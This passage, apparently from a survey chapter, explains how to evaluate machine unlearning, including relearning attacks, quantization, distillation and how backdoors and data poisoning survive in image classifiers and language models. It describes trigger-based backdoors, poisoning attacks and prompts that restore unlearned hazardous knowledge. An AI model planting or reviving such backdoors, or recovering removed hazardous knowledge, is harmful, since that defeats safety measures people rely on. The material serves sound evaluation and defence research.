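An evaluator auditing a released image classifier may have none of the forgotten images. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) introduces a test that needs only the model's weights and the name of the forgotten class. The test generates random lists of feature values and passes them to the model's last layer. The lists that the layer classifies most confidently become examples of the retained classes. Those it classifies least confidently are relabeled as the forgotten class, because they probably lie near the boundaries between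 classes. The test then retrains only the last layer on this artificial data and evaluates the retrained model on real images.

The artificial features contain no pictures of the class, so training on them can't teach the model what a cat looks like. But, as with a linear probe, features learned from other classes may be enough for the model to recognise it. Dehghani and colleagues therefore ran the test on a retrained model too. The next table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over ten runs that each removed a different class. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set, and DELETE is another method for removing classes.

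| Model | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 32.7 | 95.2 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 32.0 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 23.1 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| SalUn | 8.4 | 80.9 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 88.2 |

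The retrained model recognises a third of the images from a class it has never seen. SCRUB and fine-tuning do about the same, so their recovery is not evidence of residual knowledge. SalUn, DELETE and Bad Teacher score far above the retrained model.

Dehghani and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a *relearning score*:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

Here $R_f$ is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and $R_r$ is 1 minus any loss on the other classes. They subtract the retrained model's score for the same class to get the excess, and report the largest excess among the ten classes. This largest excess is positive for all ten methods on all three image collections, even for NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10, where average recovery is well below the control's.

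The largest difference between two models across ten classes will usually be positive even when the models are equally good on average. On Tiny-ImageNet, eight of the ten methods had lower average accuracy after the test than the retrained model.

### Return after compression

Knowledge can also return when nobody retrains the model at all. Developers often store weights with less precision to save memory, which is called *quantization*. If the allowed values are a distance $s$ apart and unlearning moved a weight by a smaller distance $\delta$, the chance that the weight now rounds to a different value is about

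$$\frac{|\delta|}{s}$$

A weight stored in four bits can take 16 values. If these are 0.01 apart and unlearning moved each weight by 0.0005, about 95 per cent of the weights will round to the same value as in the original model. Eight bits allow 256 values, so the steps are 17 times smaller and only about 15 per cent of the weights will round to the same value. The few weights that round differently at four bits change by a full step, so compression may not restore all the knowledge.

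*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* drew attention to the risk that compressing a model through quantization can bring back forgotten knowledge. Later evidence is mixed. In tests by Dorna and colleagues, compression disturbed the word-overlap metric much less than retraining did. Qian and colleagues' robustness score doesn't show how much compression contributes, because it counts only the most successful recovery method.

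Compressing the unlearned model can't teach it the forget set again, but the evaluator should still compress the original and retrained models in the same way, because rounding can change their scores too.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

In the Korean experiment, the model that started from random weights relearned almost as slowly as the English-only model it had imitated. Lee and colleagues based a remedy on this result. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one (*distillation*). The new model learns the unlearned model's remaining behavior but doesn't inherit its weights, which may still contain suppressed knowledge.

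This takes about as much work as training from scratch, so they also developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

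Those results come from small models made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. UNDO also slowed relearning on WMDP with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88 per cent lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that distillation did too little to repair the model, because they used text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. They did not test this with a longer run on WMDP.

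The result also depends on the unlearned model that the new one imitates. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU still had 6.8 per cent accuracy on the forgotten operations and only 62 per cent on the retained ones. Distillation helped less with that model than with one unlearned by another method, which had 1.3 per cent accuracy on the forgotten operations and 80 per cent on the retained ones.

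### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A developer can confine hazardous knowledge to one part of the model during pretraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small set of weights for it. Only these weights change when the model trains on text labelled hazardous. For some of the text labelled safe, the model trains with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns not to depend on them. All remaining text, including any hazardous text that the labels missed, trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

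*Selective gradient masking* still works when some hazardous text is unlabelled, because that text tends to update the reserved weights anyway. In a test where Spanish was the unwanted knowledge, the training data contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The finished model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many.

Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and counted the retraining steps needed to reach the prediction loss of an unfiltered model. The model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps and the masked model took 350. A model trained without the biology articles took 325, and one that also excluded chemistry, medicine and environment articles took 350. Masking made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient. This inefficiency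 may account for some of the masked model's early resistance to retraining, since its curve later converged with that of a weakly filtered model of equal general ability.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related method called GRAM, developed by AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each category of knowledge, such as virology or cybersecurity. The developer can keep or delete each group, so one training run with four categories gives 16 possible models. GRAM resisted retraining on a small amount of malicious data about as well as filtering did, and it matched filtering's performance at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

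The developers measured how well the models predict text, so both methods still need tests on practical tasks. GRAM is not part of any Claude model. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could put the missing information back by including it in a prompt. Neither method can help with a deletion request that arrives after training, because the developer has to choose the categories beforehand.

### How much retraining to allow

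Any capable model will relearn a forgotten subject if it is retrained on enough data, so all of them would fail a test that set no limit on the amount. In the Wikipedia experiment, biology made up 3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion words or word parts, or about 137 million. RMU's model recovered after retraining on 13 million words or word parts of biology text, about a tenth of that total. The masked model needed 92 million, about two-thirds of the total, and retraining on that much text is close to teaching the subject from scratch.

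Deeb and Roger's design allows longer retraining than most, because more training on T doesn't supply the facts in V. The evaluator can continue until accuracy on V levels off, and use the control to check whether the questions share patterns. When the test has to train on the forgotten subject itself, the start of the curve is the most informative part, before the control has learned much.

Feng and colleagues want every test, including those that use prompts, to add as little information as possible. They consider a 100-token prompt, found by automated search, that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55 per cent. They estimate that the prompt could hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the correct answers, which would take about 1,430. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no access to most of those answers. Their own experiment is more convincing.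 They trained a copy of a small Llama model to memorise the test, then used that copy to search for a prompt. The prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, although that model had not been through unlearning.

For hazardous knowledge, the evaluator should limit further training to the data and computing time an attacker could obtain, and report the amounts used with the final score. Those amounts matter less for a deletion request, where the evaluator tests whether the unlearned model relearns the deleted data faster than a model retrained without it. If the request concerns a single fact, such as someone's address, one training sentence could teach it to either model, so the evaluator should train both on other forgotten facts and then test them on that one.

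## Testing whether a backdoor survives unlearning

A backdoor has no effect without its trigger, so an evaluator has to test the unlearned model on inputs that contain the trigger. In most studies, researchers plant the backdoor themselves. They train the original model on poisoned data, use the poisoned examples as the forget set, and train a clean model for comparison. A developer who finds poison in a real data set may not know the trigger or have identified all the poisoned examples.

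### The test in order

Take an image classifier with a backdoor that makes it label any triggered picture as an aeroplane. Aeroplanes are then the backdoor's *target class*. The evaluator sets aside test pictures that no model has trained on, and adds the trigger to a copy of every picture that does not show an aeroplane. Three scores come from these pictures:

- *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered copies that the model labels as aeroplanes.
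- *Clean accuracy* is the share of all unaltered pictures that it labels correctly.
- *Target-class accuracy* is the same share for unaltered pictures of aeroplanes only.

The evaluator first confirms that the backdoor works in the original model, because some backdoors are weak from the start. In one set of experiments in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), a small patch had an attack success rate of 97 per cent, but a slight warping of the whole image reached only 60 per cent on the same type of network. A fall to 20 per cent after unlearning would mean much less for the warping trigger than for the patch.

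The evaluator then repeats the three measurements at the checkpoints of the unlearning run, on the final unlearned model and on a clean retrained model. The retrained model's attack success rate is the target, because any classifier mislabels a few pictures as aeroplanes. The number of pictures limits how much a good result can prove. If none of 1,000 triggered copies is labelled an aeroplane, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent.

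Leaving the aeroplanes out of the triggered copies also matters. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) left them in, and its retrained model had an attack success rate of about 10 per cent despite having no backdoor. One test picture in ten showed an aeroplane, and labelling it correctly counted as a successful attack.

### Why the target class needs its own score

A method can stop a backdoor by making the model unable to recognise the target class. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) is an extreme example. It leaves the weights unchanged and checks the features of each input as the model runs. If they are unusually far from those of clean pictures, it replaces them with the average features of clean pictures from the other classes. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, averaged over four kinds of trigger.

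| Features replaced | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| Unusual inputs only | 7.1 | 89.2 | 84.7 |
| All inputs | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 |

Replacing the features of every input gives a perfect attack success rate, but the model puts every picture in the same wrong class. Clean accuracy also exposes this failure, but it would be less useful if the method had destroyed only the model's ability to recognise the target class. With ten equally common classes, clean accuracy would then fall from 95.4 to about 86 per cent, which might be mistaken for ordinary damage. With 100 classes, it would fall by only about one point.

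A milder version of this problem appears in Yu's tests on three-dimensional shapes. InstantForget reduced the success rate of a patch-like trigger to zero and left clean accuracy at 83.5 per cent, but target-class accuracy was only 56.0 per cent.

None of the three scores shows whether the model now gives triggered pictures the correct label. At the setting Yu used, InstantForget replaces the features completely, so every input it flags gets the same label. The model no longer labels a triggered photograph of a dog as an aeroplane, but it has not recognised the dog either. An evaluator who wants a repaired model should therefore also report accuracy on the triggered copies.

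### When the developer has found all the poison

Unlearning is easiest when the developer has a complete list of the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues tested this case by adding a small patch to 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and labelling them as aeroplanes. Most of the unlearning methods they tested removed the backdoor and kept accuracy on clean images high.

Five methods failed in different ways. L-CODEC produced a model that labelled everything as an aeroplane, so clean accuracy was 10 per cent and attack success was nearly 100 per cent. Its target-class accuracy must have been nearly perfect, so that score is no use alone. The other four, FCS, MSG, CT and NIU, were entries in the NeurIPS unlearning competition. FCS kept its clean accuracy but had an attack success rate of 35 per cent. If the aeroplanes in the test account for about 10 points of that rate, the trigger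 worked on roughly 28 per cent of the other pictures.

In the same study, FCS and NIU were among the best methods at repairing a model trained on 2,500 wrongly labelled images without a trigger. Success with one kind of bad data therefore didn't carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran every method with the settings from its original paper, so tuning might fix some of the failures.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, came to a much harsher verdict. They also gave each method all the poisoned examples, but used three kinds of poison:

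- *Targeted poison* makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on particular inputs. In an image classifier, the targets were specific test pictures. In a language model that judged whether text was favourable, they were all the prompts that contained a trigger word, such as "Disney".
- *Indiscriminate poison* lowers an image classifier's accuracy on everything.
- *Gaussian poison* adds faint random noise to some training inputs. It does no noticeable harm, but it leaves a trace in the model that an evaluator who kept a copy of the noise can measure.

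Only the language-model attack is a backdoor in the usual sense. The methods tested included gradient ascent, SCRUB, NegGrad+, and two that change only the last few layers. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that existing methods failed to remove the effects across these kinds of poison, in both image classifiers and language models, even with what they call a relatively large compute budget. The methods showed some promise as an alternative that uses less compute than retraining, but so far they offered little benefit over it.

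SCRUB did well in the MUBox test and badly in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, and the type of poison probably explains much of the difference. In the MUBox test, every poisoned image had the trigger and the wrong label, so training the model away from that label on those images directly counteracts the backdoor. The images that Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned had tiny alterations and mostly kept their correct labels. Training a model away from the correct label on a nearly normal photograph does not directly undo the harm, which shows up on other images. The two studies also differed in their settings, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

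### How the kind of trigger changes the result

A patch may also be one of the easiest triggers to remove. Yu tested a simple method that finds the main direction in which a trigger shifts a picture's features, then subtracts that direction. The test conditions strongly favored the method, including 5,000 pairs of the same picture with and without the trigger. The next table gives the attack success rates that remained at the method's best setting.

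| Trigger | Attack success after removal, per cent |
|---|---|
| Small patch | 13.9 |
| Slight warping of the image | 68.3 |
| Faint second image over the whole picture | 88.8 |
| Faint wave pattern | 94.1 |

An evaluator who had tried only the patch would have thought that the method nearly worked.

The reason lies in the scores that the classifier's last layer gives to the classes. Let $m$ be the gap between the target class's score and the next highest score on a triggered picture. Removing the direction lowers the target's score by $\delta_t$ and raises the best score among the other classes by $\delta_o$. The label changes only if

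$$m < \delta_t + \delta_o$$

Suppose the model gives "aeroplane" 12 points and "dog" 7, so $m = 5$. If the edit takes 3 points from "aeroplane" and adds 1 to the best alternative, the lead shrinks from 5 to 1, so the model still answers "aeroplane". Across the four triggers and three random seeds, the remaining lead, $m - (\delta_t + \delta_o)$, had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of labels that changed.

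This also shows why attack success can stay high for much of an unlearning run and then fall suddenly. The target class's score can drop steadily, but the predicted label doesn't change until another class scores higher. Recording the class scores at each checkpoint would reveal the progress earlier.

An average over triggers can hide a failure. InstantForget's average attack success of 7.1 per cent comes almost entirely from the warping trigger, which succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time, so the other three must average about 0.2 per cent. The method also failed on two of eight network designs, because it no longer classified most triggered inputs as unusual. A report should give results for each trigger and network.

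### When part of the poison is still hidden

A developer will often find only some of the poisoned examples. Let $D$ be the training data, $P$ all the poisoned examples and $F$ the ones the developer has found. Unlearning meets the formal standard if it produces a model like one trained on $D \setminus F$. But to repair the model, the developer needs a model like one trained on $D \setminus P$, without any of the poisoned examples.

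If the developer in the MUBox test had found only 4,000 of the 5,000 poisoned images, the remaining 46,000 training images would still include 1,000 with the patch and the wrong label. A model retrained on them could learn the backdoor again. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) studies this problem, and *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that retraining from scratch, the usual gold standard, fails because the undetected poisoned data reintroduces the backdoor. An unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly could therefore still leave a working backdoor.

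A retain loss can make this worse because the retain set now includes the 1,000 hidden images. The model has already learned to classify these as aeroplanes, and the retain loss trains it to keep doing so. The usual retain accuracy is also flawed because it counts every poisoned label the model reproduces as correct.

Schoepf and Foster build on selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that are unusually important to the forget set. SSD does not train the model further on the remaining data, so poison hidden there has less opportunity to strengthen the backdoor. Their version is less sensitive to outliers. They report that it removes the poison better than SSD and reduces the average loss of model accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

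The other approach is to find more of the poison before unlearning. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a particular output, so a developer can start from a bad prediction and look for the training examples behind it. The study covers two attacks that change the labels of poisoned images and one, Witches' Brew, that leaves the labels unchanged, so checking them by eye would not reveal the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching attack, for their image targets.

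To test either approach, the evaluator has to change the procedure in three ways. The comparison model should train on data with all the poison removed, which is possible in an experiment because the evaluator planted it. The retain score should exclude the hidden poison. The evaluator should repeat the test with different shares of the poison identified, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and report attack success for each. For a method that searches for poison, the number of clean examples it flags by mistake also matters, because unlearning them may damage the model for no benefit.

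### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A backdoor may still respond to other triggers after the known one stops working. A network turns a picture with thousands of pixel values into a much shorter list of features, so many different changes to the picture can shift its features in a similar way. Abad and colleagues use the term *alternative trigger* for a change that looks different from the original trigger but has the same effect.

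They measure the backdoor's effect on the features at one layer as

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

where $\mu_{\text{triggered}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of the same pictures with and without the trigger. When they moved the features of 100 clean pictures along $d$, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7 per cent to 90 per cent by the time the features had gone 60 per cent of the way to those of a triggered picture.

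To find an alternative trigger, they searched for a small change to one picture that makes the model choose the target class and pushes the features along $d$. The search could alter each pixel by up to about an eighth of the full brightness range. They ran it on models that had undergone one of three kinds of repair.

BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in ways that expose a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the known trigger's success rate to between 8 and 21 per cent, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 74 to 87 per cent of pictures. NAD fine-tunes the model to imitate the internal activity of a clean one. It reduced the known trigger's success rate to between 7 and 10 per cent, but alternative triggers still succeeded 63 to 85 per cent of the time. The third repair trained the model on triggered pictures with their correct labels. It brought the success rates of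 most known triggers close to chance, but alternative triggers found before the repair often still worked.

Training on the alternative triggers themselves did no better. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed above 95 per cent for three of the four backdoors.

These numbers don't show how much of the success depends on the backdoor. Someone with access to a network's weights can usually find a small change to a picture that produces almost any label, even in a model with no backdoor. The changed picture is called an *adversarial example*. An ordinary search for adversarial examples, which ignored $d$, made the patch-backdoored model choose the target class for 99.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at the same pixel limit.

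Yu's measurements cast doubt on Abad and colleagues' argument that pushing the features along $d$ ensures that the search uses the backdoor and not some unrelated weakness. In his CIFAR-10 models, the main direction of the trigger's effect was almost parallel to the last layer's weights for the target class, aeroplane (cosine between 0.93 and 0.97). Moving a picture's features along that direction would therefore also make them more like those of an ordinary aeroplane, and might raise the probability of "aeroplane" even in a clean model.

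The same search needs to be run on a clean model with the same pixel limit. If it succeeded on 80 per cent of pictures with the clean model, an 80 per cent success rate on a repaired model would be no evidence that the backdoor had survived. In the paper's main results, clean models were tested only with the original triggers, which worked at about the rate of chance.

The alternative triggers are also less practical than a normal trigger, such as a patch that an attacker can put on any picture. Each alternative was designed for a single picture, using the model's weights. A single change that worked on many pictures in a repaired model, but not in a clean one, would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor had survived. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a trigger to future work.

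### Bringing the backdoor back by retraining

Brief retraining gives a better-controlled test. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a *retuning attack*, which Min and colleagues introduced. This relearning test for backdoors trains the repaired model for a few epochs on a data set that contains a small number of poisoned examples.

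They applied it to models repaired with three recent methods. These models all had low attack success rates at first, but after retuning, the rate rose above 80 per cent in most cases. Clean models resisted the backdoor under the same conditions, so the few poisoned examples were not enough to teach it from scratch. Most of the repaired models must have kept something that made the backdoor easier to learn.

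As in other relearning tests, the evidence is the gap between the repaired model and the clean one. The evaluator can measure this gap by gradually increasing the number of poisoned examples and recording how many each model needs before the trigger works half the time. If the repaired model needs 20 and the clean one needs 200, the repair has left most of the backdoor in place, even if both start with an attack success rate near zero.

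Zhu and colleagues define *complete backdoor unlearning* as removing all of a backdoor's effects while keeping performance on normal inputs comparable to a clean model's. They argue that the training used to remove a backdoor should affect the same features as the backdoor, but as few as possible of the features the model needs for its normal task. They report that their method, which is based on this principle, kept attack success low even after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

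An evaluator can also look for remains of the backdoor in the model's internal activations. The *Backdoor Existence Coefficient* compares the repaired model's activations with those of a clean model and the backdoored original. A simple coefficient of this kind can use centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure of similarity between two models' features that Kim and colleagues used. On triggered inputs, for one layer, it is

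$$B = \frac{\text{CKA}(\text{repaired}, \text{backdoored}) - \text{CKA}(\text{clean}, \text{backdoored})}{1 - \text{CKA}(\text{clean}, \text{backdoored})}$$

A $B$ of 0 means that the repaired model is no more similar to the backdoored model than a clean model is, and a $B$ of 1 means that the repaired model's features have the same pattern of similarities as the backdoored model's. If the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.4 and the repaired model's is 0.7, $B$ is 0.5.

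As in Kim and colleagues' comparison, some of this similarity may come only from the shared starting weights. Recalculating $B$ on the same pictures without the trigger would help show how much. If $B$ is still 0.5, the shared starting weights are enough to explain the similarity. If it drops to 0.1, the similarity is specific to triggered inputs, and the backdoor has probably left something behind.

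### Evidence that ordinary training can remove a backdoor

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors planted to make a language model produce long, exact strings of text. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that the usual safety training did not remove backdoors that changed a model's general behaviour, such as making it write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

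One likely reason for the difference is that reproducing a string requires a more exact output than writing insecure code. To reproduce a string of 100 characters, a model that writes one character at a time must get every one right. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of each character from nearly 1 to 0.98, the chance of an exact copy falls to $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 per cent. At 0.95 it is below 1 per cent. The model would still have most of the string, but a test that counts only exact copies would show almost complete removal. Insecure code can take many forms, so small changes in the model's probabilities need not make the code safe.

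Safety training and fine-tuning on ordinary text are also different treatments, so a result from one doesn't show what the other would have done to the same backdoor. For a backdoor with a long fixed output, the evaluator should report the rate of exact copies and either the share of the output that the model still reproduces or the probability it gives to each part. A retuning test on the same model would show whether the string was really gone.

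### Planting a backdoor to check a deletion

A backdoor can also help check whether data was deleted. In Sommer and colleagues' scheme, the contributors of marked photographs count how often the model still gives the false label to new pictures with the same mark.

Because a model can give that label by chance, the count has to go through a hypothesis test. Let $q$ be the probability of the false label if the company has deleted the photographs, and $p$ the probability if it has not. The contributor tests $n$ marked pictures and decides that the data is still there if at least $c$ of them get the false label. The two possible errors have probabilities

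$$\text{false accusation} = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

$$\text{missed non-deletion} = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose there are ten classes, so $q$ is about 0.1, and the mark works 60 per cent of the time on a model that has kept the data. The contributor tests 20 pictures with $c = 7$. A company that deleted the photographs would be falsely accused 0.2 per cent of the time, and one that kept them would go undetected 0.7 per cent of the time, so 20 pictures are enough even though the mark often fails.

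Approximate unlearning makes the decision harder because it can weaken the mark without removing it. If the unlearned model still gives the false label 30 per cent of the time, the same test fails to detect the mark in 61 per cent of cases. A test with 100 pictures and $c = 20$ would fail in only about 1 per cent, with the same risk of a false accusation. The contributor therefore needs to decide how weak a mark the test should detect before choosing the number of pictures.

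The formulas assume that results for different pictures are independent. That may be too optimistic, since a model slightly biased toward one class could give the false label to many marked pictures. Testing a clean model on the same pictures gives a better estimate of $q$ than assuming it is one in ten.

The Gaussian poison of Pawelczyk and colleagues avoids this difficulty and needs no false labels. The evaluator keeps a copy of the noise $\xi$ added to each training image, whose values have a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. For each image, the evaluator finds $g$, which describes how the model's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, and calculates

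$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}$$

If the model never trained on the noise, $I$ behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This follows from how the noise was made, so the evaluator doesn't need a retrained model as a baseline. In a model that trained on the noise, the mean shifts above 0.

The average of 1,000 such values has a standard error of 0.032, so an average of 0.1 would be more than three standard errors above zero and good evidence that the data had left a trace. But the same shift is very hard to detect in a single image. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of untouched images would catch only 1.3 per cent of the marked ones. The test can show that unlearning has failed for a large forget set, but it provides little evidence about any one person's photograph. It also needs access to the model's gradients,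 which a contributor would not normally have.

### Does removing a mark mean the data is gone?

*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) objects to using backdoors this way. A backdoor's features are unrelated to the remaining data, so a method can remove them without showing that it can forget ordinary examples. A photograph of a cat shares most of its features with other cat photographs, while a backdoor patch in the corner shares almost none.

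Li and colleagues' results support this objection, although they did not set out to test it. Besides the backdoor test, they used the same methods to unlearn 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images chosen at random from all classes. The next table compares the two tasks. SSD is the original version of the method that Schoepf and Foster adapted, and "second-order" is a method that makes one calculated adjustment to the weights. The accuracies are percentages for the ordinary forgetting task.

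| Method | Backdoor removed | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Yes | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| SCRUB | Yes | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Second-order | Yes | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| SSD | Yes | 52.0 | 50.1 |
| MSG | No | 87.9 | 84.2 |

SCRUB and the second-order method removed the backdoor, but the resulting models still recognised every ordinary image they were supposed to forget, as the original model did. SSD also removed the backdoor, but it ruined the model on the ordinary task. Anyone who tested only for the backdoor would have approved all three methods for deletion requests.

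MSG shows the reverse pattern. It failed to remove the backdoor, yet its forget accuracy was the closest to the retrained model's. Some of that closeness probably comes from general damage to the model, since its test accuracy was almost nine points too low. The backdoor task also had five times as many images to forget, and no method's settings were tuned for either task, so the table is better evidence that the two tasks differ than of how the methods rank.

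Research on backdoor repair supports this. According to Zhu and colleagues, existing repairs work worst against backdoors whose features overlap with those of the normal task. The easiest backdoors to remove are therefore those least like ordinary data. A planted mark is more informative about ordinary forgetting if it overlaps with normal features, so a slight change of colour or shape is a better choice than a patch.

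The objection also affects only one of the test's two possible results. If a mark still works after the company claims to have retrained without the marked photographs, the claim is false or some marked copies remained in the data. If the mark has stopped working, the company may have deleted the photographs, or it may have repaired the backdoor and kept everything else the model learned from them. The contributor can distinguish these two cases by including some unmarked photographs in the same deletion request and testing those with membership inference.

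## Unlearned models that react to a trigger

Unlearning can also create something like a backdoor in a model that had none. A method may leave the knowledge in place and train the model to fail whenever it detects the forbidden topic, so the topic works as a trigger. Scores on the forget set fall just as they would after real removal, but the model can also fail on harmless questions that mention the topic, and it may still correctly answer questions that avoid the topic's usual words.

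A model can satisfy RMU's objective by learning to tell hazardous text from ordinary text, without losing any facts. That would explain why RMU's model failed on SUITE's direct questions about the Challenger disaster but still gave most of the facts in response to indirect questions that avoided the shuttle's name. It would also explain why the name alone made the model break down.

### How a forbidden word spoils a harmless question

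Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe unlearning as an accidental backdoor attack. The forget set takes the place of the poisoned examples, and its words become the triggers. For RMU, the run trains the model towards

$$z_\theta(x) \approx \begin{cases} c\,u & \text{if } x \text{ is in the forget set} \\ z_0(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the retain set} \end{cases}$$

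where $z_\theta(x)$ stands for the model's activations on text $x$, $z_0(x)$ for the original model's activations, $u$ for the random direction and $c$ for the strength of the push. The objective doesn't cover a harmless question that happens to contain a forget-set word. If that word moves the activations part of the way towards $cu$, the later layers receive a garbled signal, and the answer may be wrong or meaningless.

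Dang and colleagues extend the argument to NPO and similar methods, which raise the loss on the forget set directly. They add a small random vector to the activations, with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in each direction, and approximate the average change in the loss as

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

where $\text{Tr}(H)$ adds up how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves upwards, random noise raises it, so they conclude that the two families of methods do much the same thing. But the formula shows only that noise raises the loss, and a method can raise the loss in many other ways. RMU's push is also large and always in the same direction, unlike the small random vector in the derivation. The experiments are better evidence.

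The main test used Zephyr-7B and questions from MMLU. In each question, Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. A question about the capital of Australia might then have the options Canberra, Sydney, Perth and SARS-CoV-2. The correct answer remains, so a model that had only lost its knowledge of virology should answer as accurately as before.

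All nine unlearned models were less accurate than the original. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.3 per cent for RMU and two close relatives, and by 43.3 per cent for six versions of NPO, SimNPO and DPO. These figures must be percentages of the original accuracy rather than percentage points, because the largest is 58.4 and Zephyr scores only about 58 per cent on ordinary MMLU. Starting from 58 per cent, RMU's loss of 19.0 per cent would leave an accuracy of about 47 per cent, and the largest loss would leave about 24 per cent, which is the level of guessing.

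Accuracy on the altered questions also tended to fall as the push $c$ grew, which is consistent with the push causing the failures. Deeper layers need a larger $c$ for effective unlearning, so Dang and colleagues recommend applying RMU at an earlier layer.

### Adding noise to the retained examples

Their remedy, *random noise augmentation* (RNA), changes the retain loss. RNA adds random noise $\delta$ to the original model's activations at one layer, so the unlearned model trains to match a slightly disturbed original. For RMU, the retain loss becomes

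$$\|z_\theta(x) - (z_0(x) + \delta)\|^2$$

RNA trains a model with small disturbances, which should make it less sensitive to the disturbance from a stray forget-set word. It needs almost no extra computation.

The next table shows the results for Zephyr-7B in per cent. Adaptive RMU adjusts how strongly it pushes for each example, and RSV pushes activations away from their original position in a random direction. KL and MSE are two forms of retain loss. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the recovery rate is the share of lost accuracy that RNA restored.

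| Method | Accuracy lost | Recovery rate with RNA | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0 | 34.2 | 12.5 |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.2 | 81.7 | 5.5 |
| RSV | 20.8 | 83.2 | 3.5 |
| NPO + KL | 50.9 | 60.9 | 19.9 |
| NPO + MSE | 27.8 | 18.5 | 22.7 |
| DPO + KL | 31.8 | 32.9 | 21.3 |
| DPO + MSE | 58.4 | 91.4 | 5.0 |
| SimNPO + KL | 44.4 | 32.3 | 30.1 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 47.9 | 74.2 | 12.4 |

RNA helped every method, but by very different amounts. DPO with the MSE loss went from the worst result to the second best, while NPO with the same retain loss regained less than a fifth of what it had lost. Accuracy on WMDP and ordinary MMLU stayed about the same. On eight other benchmarks, scores often changed by less than one point, though NPO with the KL loss lost 2.6 points on a test of truthfulness. Too much noise made accuracy on the altered questions fall again.

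Dang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. They estimate the probability that a forget-set word no longer raises the loss as

$$p \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+r}\right)$$

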